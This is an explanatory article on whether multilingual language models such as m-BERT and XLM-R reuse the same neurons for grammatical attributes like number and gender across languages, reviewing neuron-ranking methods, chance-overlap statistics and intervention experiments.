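# Whether neurons that carry grammatical properties are shared across languages in multilingual language models

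## Grammatical attributes, neurons and chance overlap

A multilingual language model is a neural network that handles text in many languages with one set of parameters. Two early examples are Google's multilingual BERT (m-BERT, 2018) and Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R, 2019), which each cover about a hundred languages. Much of the work on grammar inside such models began with these two. Neither was trained on matched translations, yet m-BERT, when trained further on a task in English, can often do the same task passably in Spanish or Hindi. Many researchers have attributed this to word pieces that related languages share. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) proposed another explanation, which is that the models come to use the same neurons for the same grammatical function in different languages, even when the languages share no vocabulary.

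A multilingual model might use the same neurons for a grammatical property in every language, so that the neurons for "plural" in Spanish are also the neurons for "plural" in Finnish and Arabic. It might instead use separate neurons for each language. It could also fall somewhere in between, for example by sharing neurons only among related languages, or for number but not for case. To find out, researchers can locate the neurons for each property in each language and count how many are shared.

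### Attributes and their values

A morphosyntactic attribute is a grammatical category, such as number, gender, tense or case, that takes one of a few values. Number is singular or plural in English, and some languages also have a dual, for exactly two things. Kibort, in *Typology of grammatical features*, insists on distinguishing the category from its values, since a word like "gender" can mean either the whole category or one of the noun classes in it.

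Languages mark these values in different ways. The English phrase *the new cars* marks number only on the noun, while Spanish *los coches nuevos* marks it on the article, the noun and the adjective. In Russian *sobakam*, "to the dogs", a single ending marks both the plural and the dative, the case of a recipient. A Georgian verb can mark the person and number of both its subject and its object.

Languages also differ in which attributes they have. The Surrey Morphology Group's *Grammatical Features Inventory* includes a map of 256 languages, which have anywhere from no genders to five or more. Iggesen's *Number of Cases* covers 261 languages and finds that 100 have no case endings on nouns. Nose's *Diversity of Cases* contrasts Chinese, which has none, with Hungarian, which has more than ten. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether Chinese and Hungarian share case neurons. Two languages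 can only be compared on an attribute that both mark, and even then the lists of values may not match.

Some grammatical attributes seem more likely than others to share neurons across languages. Plural means "more than one" in much the same way everywhere, whereas gender is mostly conventional. For example, the word for onion is feminine in both Spanish and German, but no property of onions explains this. A model could therefore reuse its plural neurons across languages more easily than its feminine ones, at least for nouns that do not name people or animals.

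Linguists use the term "morphosyntactic" more narrowly than the neuron studies do. For Kibort, an attribute is morphosyntactic only if it takes part in agreement or government. In agreement, a word takes its value from another word, as a Spanish adjective takes the plural from its noun. In government, a word requires another word to have a value that the first does not have itself, as when a verb requires its object to be in the accusative. Tense in most familiar languages does not qualify, because no other word in the clause requires the verb to be in the past. The neuron studies count tense, mood and even part of speech as morphosyntactic, along with number and gender.

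### Where the labels come from

To find neurons for grammatical number, researchers need thousands of words in many languages, all labelled for number in the same way. Most of these words come from Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project with over 600 contributors that publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with the grammar of each word. Each word is labelled with its dictionary form (the lemma), a part of speech, a set of morphological features and a syntactic link to another word (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020, *Universal Dependencies v2*). Several of the early neuron studies used release 2.1, from November 2017, which covered 60 languages. UD had grown to 186 languages by November 2025, according to its list of releases, and the May 2026 release contains 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

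UniMorph, a sister project, consists of tables that list the forms of each word, with a tag for each form. English *drinks*, for example, has the tag V;PRS;3;SG, which stands for verb, present, third person, singular. *UniMorph 4.0* (Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) describes the tagging scheme, which began with 23 attributes and over 212 values and now covers 182 languages. UniMorph has no sentences, so the experiments take words in their sentences from UD and translate the labels into UniMorph's scheme. The sentences are needed because a word like English *make* is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", and a table of forms doesn't show which one a given sentence contains.

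Translation from UD to UniMorph is imperfect. Kirov, Cotterell and colleagues (2018), in *UniMorph 2.0*, estimated that 68% of UD's features had a direct UniMorph equivalent, and that those features covered 97% of complete tags. These figures compare the schemes only on paper. McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues (2018), in *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology*, built the converter that the neuron studies use, and checked how often a converted tag appeared in UniMorph's table for the same word. With a plain lookup, the tag appeared for 17% of Spanish words and 42% of English words. Language-specific corrections raised these figures to 98% and 90%, but Dutch stayed at 12%. The average across languages was 64%.

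Part of the problem comes from the treebanks. The Portuguese annotators marked *refrescante* ("refreshing") as masculine because it stood next to a masculine noun, but the same word has no gender in another language's treebank, where it appears in a translation of the same phrase. The Spanish verb *vas* ("you go") is mislabelled as feminine and plural because it ends like a feminine plural noun. These problems affect the neuron experiments less than the averages suggest, since an experiment on number needs only the number label to be right. But wherever the treebanks of two languages follow different conventions for labelling the same attribute, the neuron rankings will differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the model.

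### Two things called a neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then outputs one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. In m-BERT and the smaller XLM-R, this vector has 768 entries. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) uses "neuron" for a single dimension in the output of any component. By this definition, one BERT layer has 768 neurons, and one attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) has 64.

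Two of these uses recur in the work on grammar. A *hidden dimension* is one of the 768 coordinates that a layer passes to the next. A *feed-forward neuron* sits inside the layer, in a block that takes in the token's vector, computes many weighted sums (3,072 in m-BERT), applies an activation function to each, and combines the results back into 768 numbers. Because the activation function works on each feed-forward neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single one to respond to a single thing. No such function is applied to each hidden dimension, so the model may just as well spread a property over many of them. Studies that rank neurons for grammatical attributes mostly look at hidden dimensions, while studies of language-specific neurons, which are active mainly on text in one or two languages, mostly look at feed-forward neurons, so a count of one kind does not carry over to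 the other.

The models also differ. m-BERT and XLM-R are encoders, which process a whole sentence at once and are trained to predict hidden words. Generative models, the type behind current chatbots, predict each token from the ones before it, so a word's vector can't reflect anything later in the sentence. UD can be used to study both types. In a paper from the 2026 workshop on Universal Dependencies, Hiroshi Matsuda and Masayuki Asahara used UD treebanks in 33 languages to track how the generative model OLMo-2 acquires syntax over 24 stages of training.

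### From labelled words to an overlap count

Later ranking experiments follow the method of *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), which covered 36 languages. To study number in Spanish, for example, researchers run a Spanish treebank through the model and keep the vector of every word marked as singular or plural, paired with that label. If the model splits a word into several tokens, they can average the tokens' vectors. They then look for the small set of neurons from which the label is easiest to predict.

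In symbols, let $h$ be a word's vector, $v$ the value of its attribute, and $C$ a set of $k$ neurons. The aim is the set

$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{|C|=k} \sum_{n} \log p(v_n \mid h_{n,C})$$

where $h_{n,C}$ is the vector of word $n$ cut down to the neurons in $C$, and $p$ is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the value. Nobody can try every set, because 768 neurons have $2^{768}$ subsets. Even adding one neuron at a time, always the one that helps most, would mean training more than 37,000 probes to reach a set of 50. The ranking methods are different shortcuts around this cost, and they do not always pick the same neurons.

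The result is a ranking of neurons, and the first $k$ form the top-k set. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough, on average, to recover a reasonable amount of the information, and that further neurons added little. Two neurons in m-BERT largely separate the English past tense from the present. The number needed varies with the language. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) found that gender in m-BERT was harder to recover and spread over more neurons in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

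With a top-k set for each language, the last step is to count the neurons that appear in both. That number is the overlap.

### How much overlap chance alone produces

Two sets drawn at random from the same neurons will usually have some members in common. Take the first set of $k$ neurons as fixed. Any neuron in the second set has a probability of $k/d$ of being in the first, where $d$ is the number of neurons to choose from. There are $k$ of them, so the expected overlap is

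$$k \times \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}.$$

For 100 of 768 neurons, this gives a chance overlap of 13.02 neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) reach the same figure by a longer counting argument in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. As a fraction of the set, chance overlap is $k/d$, so it grows with the size of the set.

| Size of each top-k set | Neurons to choose from | Chance overlap | As a share of the set | Highest possible fold enrichment |
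|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 768 | 1.2 | 3.9% | 25.6 |
| 50 | 768 | 3.3 | 6.5% | 15.4 |
| 100 | 768 | 13.0 | 13.0% | 7.7 |
| 50 | 1,024 (XLM-R-large) | 2.4 | 4.9% | 20.5 |

Fold enrichment is the observed overlap divided by the chance overlap, or $m d / k^2$ for $m$ shared neurons. It makes results from different set sizes easier to compare. For example, an overlap of 30% is 4.6 times chance when the sets have 50 neurons and 2.3 times chance when they have 100. The comparison is still imperfect because the maximum fold enrichment, $d/k$, shrinks as the sets grow.

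An average does not tell us whether a particular result is surprising. For that one needs the probability that two random sets share $m$ neurons or more, which the hypergeometric distribution supplies:

$$P(M \geq m) = \sum_{i=m}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{i}\binom{d-k}{k-i}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick the second set. The numerator is the number of ways to pick $i$ of the second set's members from the first set and the other $k-i$ from outside it. For sets of 50 out of 768, the chance of sharing 7 or more is about 3.7%, and the chance of sharing 10 or more is about 1 in 1,300.

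For a single pair of languages, 7 shared neurons would pass the usual 5% threshold, but that threshold is far too lenient when many pairs are tested. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues compared 666 pairs for grammatical number, and about 24 of 666 pairs of random sets would share 7 or more neurons. They therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which holds the most extreme result to a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of tests and relaxes the threshold slightly for each result after that. With 666 tests, the first threshold is 0.000075, and a pair needs 12 shared neurons to meet it. A pair that misses the corrected threshold may still share more neurons than expected by chance, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the two languages use separate neurons.

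The calculation also assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be picked, which is not true of real neurons. If a few neurons vary a lot and rank highly for almost any attribute, two languages will overlap above chance even if they share no neurons specific to grammar. Comparing different attributes, such as Spanish number and French tense, helps to detect this. Overlap would probably be below 100% even if the languages shared all their grammatical neurons, because when several neurons carry the same information, two samples of text from a single language could yield somewhat different top-k sets.

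### What "shared" can mean

Overlap well above chance between two languages shows only that the same neurons are *informative* about the attribute in both, though people are often tempted to infer more.

Neurons that overlap between languages may still encode the values differently. If a neuron is high for plurals and low for singulars in Spanish, and the reverse in Finnish, it would rank near the top in both languages and count fully towards the overlap, because the rankings ignore the sign. But a probe trained on this neuron in Spanish would label Finnish plurals as singular and singulars as plural. A stronger claim is that the same *direction* encodes the value, meaning that the difference between the average vectors of plural and singular words points the same way in both languages. A direction can spread across hundreds of hidden dimensions with a little weight on each, so two languages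 could have nearly the same direction even if their top-50 sets only partly agree.

The model also may not use those neurons, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's predictions. Antverg and Belinkov made this one of their two main objections to the early studies, and found that the neurons that encode an attribute overlap with the neurons the model *uses* for it, but are not the same. Testing for use requires changing the neurons while the model runs and checking what it predicts. If the model uses the neurons for tense, changing them should turn *sleeps* into *slept*. An unrelated word would only show that the intervention had damaged the model.

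If languages share one store of grammatical neurons, top-k sets should overlap far above chance, a probe trained on Spanish should work on Finnish, and changing the neurons found in Spanish should also alter Finnish plurals. If each language has its own store, overlap should be near the chance level of $k^2/d$, and changing the Spanish neurons should not affect Finnish plurals. The existence of language-specific neurons does not by itself show that the stores are separate, because those neurons may have nothing to do with grammar. A neuron that is active only on Finnish text may be handling Finnish vocabulary or spelling while the plural is encoded elsewhere.

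## Nine languages and three ways of ranking neurons

Antverg and Belinkov (ICLR 2022) mainly studied how to rank neurons, but they also counted how many neurons recur across languages. The overlap ranged from large to almost none, depending on which of three rankings they used.

Antverg and Belinkov studied m-BERT and XLM-R, treating each hidden dimension as a neuron, with 768 in each of layers 2, 7 and 12. The nine languages were Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 13 attributes included number, gender, case, tense and part of speech. Not every language marks every attribute, and some values are too rare to study, which left 52 of the 117 possible combinations of language and attribute. They dropped any value with fewer than 100 different words in any part of the data. This mostly removed function words, whose labels a probe could memorise.

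### LINEAR

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced the method that Antverg and Belinkov call LINEAR, under the name linguistic correlation analysis. It starts with a logistic regression classifier, which predicts the value of an attribute from all 768 neurons at once. For each value, such as "plural", the classifier learns one weight per neuron. Training minimises

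$$-\sum_{n} \log p_\theta(v_n \mid h_n) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The sum over words measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes most weights to zero, and if two neurons carry the same information it tends to keep only one of them. The $\lambda_2$ penalty tends to divide the weight between them. Dalvi and colleagues combined the penalties because they expected some properties to sit in single neurons and others in groups.

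The ranking puts the neurons with the largest absolute weights first. In the original version, each value of a grammatical property contributed the same number of neurons. If ten neurons mattered for one case and only two for another, the top ten would include five for each case, and three of the second case's five would be useless. Antverg and Belinkov instead averaged each neuron's absolute weights over all the values.

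### GAUSSIAN

GAUSSIAN is the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. For each value $v$, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of the words with that value. The distribution has a mean $\mu_v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which records how the neurons vary together. The probe then asks which value's distribution makes a new word's vector most likely, allowing for how common each value is:

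$$p(v \mid h_C) \propto p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C})$$

With a normal distribution, one can get a probe for any subset $C$ of the neurons just by deleting the other neurons' entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. One round of fitting therefore gives a probe for every subset.

The ranking comes from a greedy search. At each step, the search adds the neuron that most improves the prediction of held-out words, and it never removes a neuron it has already added.

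### PROBELESS

Antverg and Belinkov's own method, PROBELESS, involves no classifier. For each value $z$, they average the vectors of all the words with that value, which gives a mean vector $q(z)$. The score of neuron $i$ is the sum of the differences between its means, over all pairs of values:

$$r_i = \sum_{\{z,z'\}} \left| q_i(z) - q_i(z') \right|$$

Number has only two values, singular and plural, so the score is the gap between their means. The table shows invented figures for three neurons in a language with three genders.

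| Neuron | Masculine mean | Feminine mean | Neuter mean | PROBELESS score | Standard deviation within a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | −4.0 | −3.2 | −3.9 | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 4.0 |

PROBELESS ranks C first, then A, then B, but its score leaves out the last column. A is a much better guide to gender than C. A's masculine and feminine means are two standard deviations apart, so the two groups of words overlap little, while C's are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

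PROBELESS also scores each neuron on its own. Sajjad and colleagues point out in their survey that such methods cannot find neurons that are informative only in combination.

### The same count under three rankings

Antverg and Belinkov took the top 100 neurons for each attribute in each language and compared them at layer 7 of m-BERT. Under the PROBELESS ranking, the top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. About 13 would be expected by chance, so the overlap was 5.4 times chance, where the maximum possible is 7.7 times. Several other attributes also shared many neurons across languages. The overlaps were smaller under the LINEAR ranking, and there were almost none under GAUSSIAN.

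The figure of 70 is an example rather than an average. Spanish and French are also a favourable pair, because they are closely related and share many word pieces. A high overlap between them could come from shared vocabulary as easily as from shared grammar.

The three rankings agree to some extent within a single language. Three random sets of 100 neurons would have about 1.7 in common, and the three top-100 sets had more than that for every combination of language, attribute and layer. LINEAR and PROBELESS usually agreed most with each other. So GAUSSIAN finds some of the same neurons as the other methods, but its top neurons in one language are rarely its top neurons in another.

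### Why a greedy search can miss sharing

Suppose two neurons, A and B, are near-copies of each other, and both carry grammatical number in Spanish and French. In the Spanish data, A happens to predict the labels slightly better, so the greedy search picks A and then passes over B, which now adds almost nothing. In the French data, B happens to predict slightly better, so the search picks B and passes over A. The model uses the same two neurons for both languages, but the measured overlap is zero. PROBELESS would give both neurons a high score in both languages.

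The effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose every informative neuron belonged to a group of five near-copies, and the search picked one from each group roughly at random. Two languages with identical neurons would then share only a fifth of their top-k sets. For sets of 100, that is 20 neurons, not far above the 13 expected by chance.

Two other features of GAUSSIAN probably lower its overlap. First, the probe models a neuron badly if its values don't follow a normal distribution, so it gains little from adding that neuron even if the neuron is informative. Second, about 35 neurons already hold a reasonable amount of the information in m-BERT, so many of the later choices in a top 100 add almost nothing and can depend on chance variation in the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stopped at 50 neurons.

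This would explain the order of the results. GAUSSIAN penalises redundancy most and finds the least sharing, PROBELESS ignores redundancy and finds the most, and LINEAR, whose two penalties have opposite effects, falls in between. A low overlap from a greedy ranking is therefore weak evidence that models use separate neurons for each language. The same caution applies to the results of Stańczak and colleagues, who used a different probe in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* but also selected neurons greedily.

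### Why differences between means can exaggerate sharing

PROBELESS has the opposite problem, as neuron C in the table shows. A neuron whose values vary widely will often have a sizeable gap between any two groups of words, if only because the groups differ in topic or word frequency. Such neurons could rank highly for many languages and attributes.

Multilingual models contain neurons with unusually large values. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) studied the last layer of m-BERT and XLM-R in six languages. In XLM-R, a single neuron accounted for 88% to 90% of the average similarity between randomly chosen words in every language. In m-BERT, no neuron accounted for more than about 4%. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found the same dominant neuron in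 XLM-R, number 588, but also two large ones in m-BERT, numbers 227 and 195. They used a different version of m-BERT and averaged over whole sentences. The largest of these outliers appeared in all or most of the languages they tested.

These outliers alone can't explain the 70 shared neurons, because there are only a handful of them and a dimension that is large but nearly constant has almost no gap between singular and plural. But they show that scale varies enormously between neurons and that this pattern recurs across languages, so milder differences in scale could affect much of a top 100.

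Comparing different attributes partly checks whether neurons with a large spread explain the overlap. In XLM-R, every pair of top-100 sets overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, even when both the language and the attribute differed. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes, but neurons with a large spread would produce the same pattern. In m-BERT, some pairs overlapped less than chance predicts, which would not happen if the same large-spread neurons filled every ranking. The m-BERT result for Spanish and French number is therefore the safer evidence of sharing.

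The obvious remedy is to divide the gap by the neuron's spread. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) tried a version that divides by the neuron's range. The neurons it selected overlapped more with those selected by PROBELESS than with those from any other ranking, which suggests that scale only partly explains the PROBELESS ranking. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) selected feed-forward neurons by their t-statistic, which is the difference between two means divided by its standard error. A t-statistic would rank neuron A far above neuron C.

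LINEAR also depends on scale, since a neuron with small values needs a larger weight than one with large values to have the same effect on the prediction. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) rescaled every neuron to the same mean and variance before ranking. Neurons from BERT's last layer then made up a substantial part of the top neurons for part of speech.

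### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Because the rankings disagree so much, it would help to know which is best. The usual test was to train the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking, using only the top-ranked neurons, and measure its accuracy. GAUSSIAN generally did well on this test, which would favour the ranking that finds almost no sharing.

Antverg and Belinkov first object that the test does not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. To separate them, they tested both the LINEAR and the GAUSSIAN classifier with seven rankings: the three real ones, the same three reversed, and a random one. With the same classifier, the real rankings generally beat the random one, which generally beat the reversed ones, so all three methods find informative neurons. But in many cases the GAUSSIAN classifier did better with random neurons, or even with those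 at the bottom of a ranking, than the LINEAR classifier did with its own best neurons. In other cases the GAUSSIAN classifier failed, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common value would have.

Part of its success came from memorisation. A standard way to detect this is to give each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and train the classifier on those labels, which it can only learn by memorising words. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Beyond a certain number of neurons, LINEAR was more selective than GAUSSIAN under every ranking.

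The GAUSSIAN ranking still had an advantage for small sets of neurons, where even the LINEAR classifier was more accurate with GAUSSIAN's choices than with its own. LINEAR's own choices gave it better accuracy only as the sets grew. This fits the account of redundancy above, since avoiding neurons that duplicate each other should help most when only a few can be kept. PROBELESS usually did worse than both in these tests.

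Fan and colleagues measured how far each method agrees with the others instead of using probe accuracy. On parts of speech in English BERT, PROBELESS had the highest agreement score, 0.53, and GAUSSIAN the lowest, 0.17, compared with 0.02 for random neurons. They acknowledge that a method can score low because it differs from several similar methods, even if it is equally valid. This probably lowered GAUSSIAN's score, because it skips neurons that nearly duplicate others and so disagrees with methods that include them.

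### Shifting neurons to change a word's grammar

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection was that the model may not use the neurons that encode an attribute. This objection applies to every test described so far, so they changed the neurons inside the model and looked at the words it produced.

They tried two interventions. One was ablation, which sets the top $k$ neurons to zero. The other, which they call translation, shifts each neuron towards the mean of a different value. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, they replaced each top-ranked neuron $h_i$ with

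$$h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i(\text{feminine}) - q_i(\text{masculine})\bigr)$$

and left the other neurons alone. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero at the bottom of the ranking. They applied the shift to every word in the sentence that has the attribute, so in a Spanish sentence the articles and adjectives change along with the nouns.

They measured success as the share of all outputs that had the correct lemma but the wrong value of the grammatical property. For tense, turning *makes* into *made* counts as a success. *Prepared* does not count, because the lemma has changed, and neither does *make*, which is still in the present tense.

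For Spanish gender at layer 2 of m-BERT, shifting the 50 neurons ranked highest by PROBELESS produced the intended error, the correct lemma with the wrong gender, in 37% of outputs. The total error rate was 49%, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Ablating the same neurons produced the intended error in 0% of outputs and errors of any kind in only 1%.

Ablation, which sets neurons to zero, failed in almost every setting. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could ablate about 400 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. The errors that did appear were mostly common words like *and*, and later stray punctuation. One likely reason is that gender is encoded redundantly, so the remaining neurons still carry it. Another is that ablation removes evidence for one gender without adding evidence for the other.

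The shift worked much better in some cases than in others, as the results for m-BERT with PROBELESS show. Each cell gives the share of outputs with the correct lemma and the wrong value, followed by the number of neurons shifted, both at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much.

| Language and attribute | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 6% (90) | 11% (50) | 17% (110) |
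| Spanish number | 35% (60) | 25% (30) | 40% (80) |
| French number | 25% (60) | 20% (30) | 33% (120) |
| Spanish gender | 37% (50) | 33% (30) | 35% (60) |
| French gender | 22% (60) | 17% (30) | 20% (60) |
| English tense | 38% (30) | 34% (30) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish tense | 27% (60) | 20% (60) | 33% (60) |
| French tense | 13% (70) | 8% (70) | 15% (90) |

PROBELESS scored highest of the three rankings in 19 of these 24 cases, and LINEAR in the other five. In XLM-R the two were close, with PROBELESS ahead in 11 cases, LINEAR in eight, and five ties. GAUSSIAN never came first in either model, so it was the worst guide to what the model uses, even though it did best with small sets of neurons in the probing tests.

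However, the comparison somewhat favors PROBELESS. How far the intervention moves each neuron depends on the gap between that neuron's means, and PROBELESS picks the neurons with the largest gaps. It therefore tends to pick the neurons that this intervention moves furthest.

The pushes were also very large. Antverg and Belinkov tried several strengths and settled on a maximum coefficient of 8, so the top-ranked neuron's value shifted by eight times the difference between its averages for masculine and feminine words. The model clearly responds to these neurons when they take extreme values, but it is less certain that their ordinary variation determines a word's gender.

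### No test across languages

Antverg and Belinkov ran the interventions only in English, Spanish and French, because the software they used to analyse the outputs did not support their other six languages. For each language, they took both the ranking and the means from that same language, so they never used neurons found in one language to control another.

The study therefore supports two separate claims: many of the same neurons are informative about number in Spanish and French, and within each language, shifting the top-ranked neurons changes the number of the output. It does not show that the shared neurons cause the change in both languages. At layer 7, the effect levelled off after 30 neurons in each language. The two languages share 70 of their top 100 neurons, which leaves 30 unshared in each, so the top 30 in Spanish and the top 30 in French could have no neuron in common. That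 would be surprising, but the published figures do not rule it out. The overlap also does not show that the shared neurons move in the same direction in both languages.

A direct test would rank the neurons on Spanish data, then shift the top-ranked ones in French sentences, using the French means. If French words changed number about as often as they do with the French ranking, the two languages would be using largely the same neurons. Repeating the test with the Spanish means would show whether those neurons encode number in the same direction in both languages. Neurons ranked for a different attribute, such as tense, would serve as a control, because shifting large-scale neurons that affect everything would also change number. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) came closer to such a test by selecting neurons for their effect on the model's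 handling of agreement, and found that generative models share them across languages.

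## Forty-three languages and fourteen grammatical attributes

Antverg and Belinkov's figure of 70 shared neurons came from a single pair of related languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak and colleagues counted shared neurons for 14 attributes in 43 languages (42 according to their appendix). They used m-BERT, XLM-R-base and XLM-R-large, and again treated each hidden dimension as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons per layer in the first two models and 1,024 in the third. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons for an attribute, or about 10 neurons, compared with about three expected by chance.

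An earlier, smaller study of m-BERT had suggested the same. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak and colleagues) compared the top 30 neurons in six languages. For number, these neurons overlapped significantly among Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian, but not Finnish. For case, the overlap was particularly strong between Russian and Polish. Both studies used the same kind of probe.

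### One probe for every set of neurons

GAUSSIAN avoids training a new probe for every set of neurons by assuming that the neurons follow a normal distribution. The latent-variable probe drops that assumption. It has a single group of weights $\theta$, trained to work with whatever neurons happen to be available, and it treats the set $C$ as an unknown. The probability of a value $v$ is then an average over every possible set:

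$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\, p(C)$$

Here $p(C)$ is uniform, so every set counts equally. To apply the probe to one set, Stańczak and colleagues replace all the neurons outside it with zeros. The sum would have eight terms with three neurons, but with 768 it has about $10^{231}$, too many for any computer to add up.

They therefore maximise something smaller that a computer can estimate. Let $q(C)$ be a second distribution over sets, which the probe learns along with its weights. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(C)$ changes nothing, and it turns the sum into an average under $q$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

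$$\log \sum_C p_\theta(v, C \mid h) = \log \sum_C q(C)\,\frac{p_\theta(v, C \mid h)}{q(C)} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(v, C \mid h)\bigr] + H(q)$$

The right-hand side is the variational bound. Its first term is an average over sets drawn from $q$, and Stańczak and colleagues found that five draws were enough to approximate it. The second term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of $q$. It is larger when $q$ spreads its probability over many sets, so it discourages the probe from settling on one set too early.

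For $q$ they chose Poisson sampling, which selects each neuron independently. Neuron $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and enters the set with probability $w_i/(1+w_i)$, so a weight of 1 gives it a 50% chance and a weight of 3 gives it a 75% chance. Training raises a neuron's weight if the sets that include it tend to predict the labels well.

LINEAR is the special case in which every coin lands heads, so the classifier trains only with all 768 neurons present. It performs poorly when most of them are removed. Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on random sets of neurons for 29 combinations of language and attribute. They scored each probe by normalised mutual information, which is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute's value that the probe removes. With 50 neurons, the coin-flip probe beat LINEAR in 99% of the experiments but beat GAUSSIAN in only 49%. GAUSSIAN was more accurate,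 at 80% to 70%, but it gave its wrong answers such high probability that its average score was −1.20, compared with 0.03 for the coin-flip probe.

A score of 0.03 is still very low. Another version of the probe, which fixes the size of the set before choosing its members, scored 0.18. Stańczak and colleagues used the coin-flip version for the large study because it is faster, though it is weaker at their set size of 50. On six of the combinations, they also retrained an ordinary probe for every set, which took hours instead of minutes. With 50 random neurons, the retrained probe scored 0.36 and the coin-flip version scored 0.11.

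The coin flips may also reduce GAUSSIAN's problem with near-copies. If neurons A and B carry the same information, A is often missing from a sampled set that contains B, so training tends to give weight to both. A greedy search can then benefit from adding B after A.

### From treebanks to top-50 sets

Stańczak and colleagues took the labelled words from UD 2.1 but replaced its division into training and test data with one based on lemmas, so that all forms of a word fall on the same side. If *perro* is in the Spanish training data, *perros* can't be in the test data. Memorising that *perros* is plural therefore doesn't help a probe on the test data. It has to rely on something that also holds for words it wasn't trained on. The researchers also dropped any lemma with fewer than 20 occurrences in its part of the data.

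Each attribute in each language had its own probe, trained on the last layer of the model. A greedy search then selected 50 neurons one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved prediction on the test words. The limit of 50 was a compromise between keeping the set small and capturing most of the information.

Using the last layer probably lowers the overlap. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained classifiers to identify a token's language from each layer's output. In several model families, including m-BERT and XLM-R, the language was harder to identify from the middle layers than from the last ones. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) also found that representations were most alike across languages in the middle layers. Antverg and Belinkov's count of 70 came from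 layer 7 of 12, so it differs from the 20% average in layer, as well as in ranking method and set size.

### Number is shared widely and mood hardly at all

The table gives the proportion of language pairs whose overlap was significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The last two columns show the smallest overlap that meets the strictest threshold for each attribute, calculated from the hypergeometric formula.

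| Attribute | Pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large | Neurons needed (of 768) | Neurons needed (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 12 | 11 |
| Number | 666 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 12 | 10 |
| Gender | 378 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 12 | 10 |
| Tense | 325 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 12 | 10 |
| Case | 300 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 11 | 10 |
| Person | 276 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 11 | 10 |
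| Aspect | 153 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 11 | 10 |
| Mood | 105 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 11 | 9 |
| Definiteness | 45 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 10 | 9 |
| Finiteness | 45 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |
| Animacy | 28 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 10 | 9 |
| Comparison (*big*, *bigger*) | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9 | 8 |
| Polarity (affirmative, negative) | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 | 7 |
| Possession | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 | 6 |

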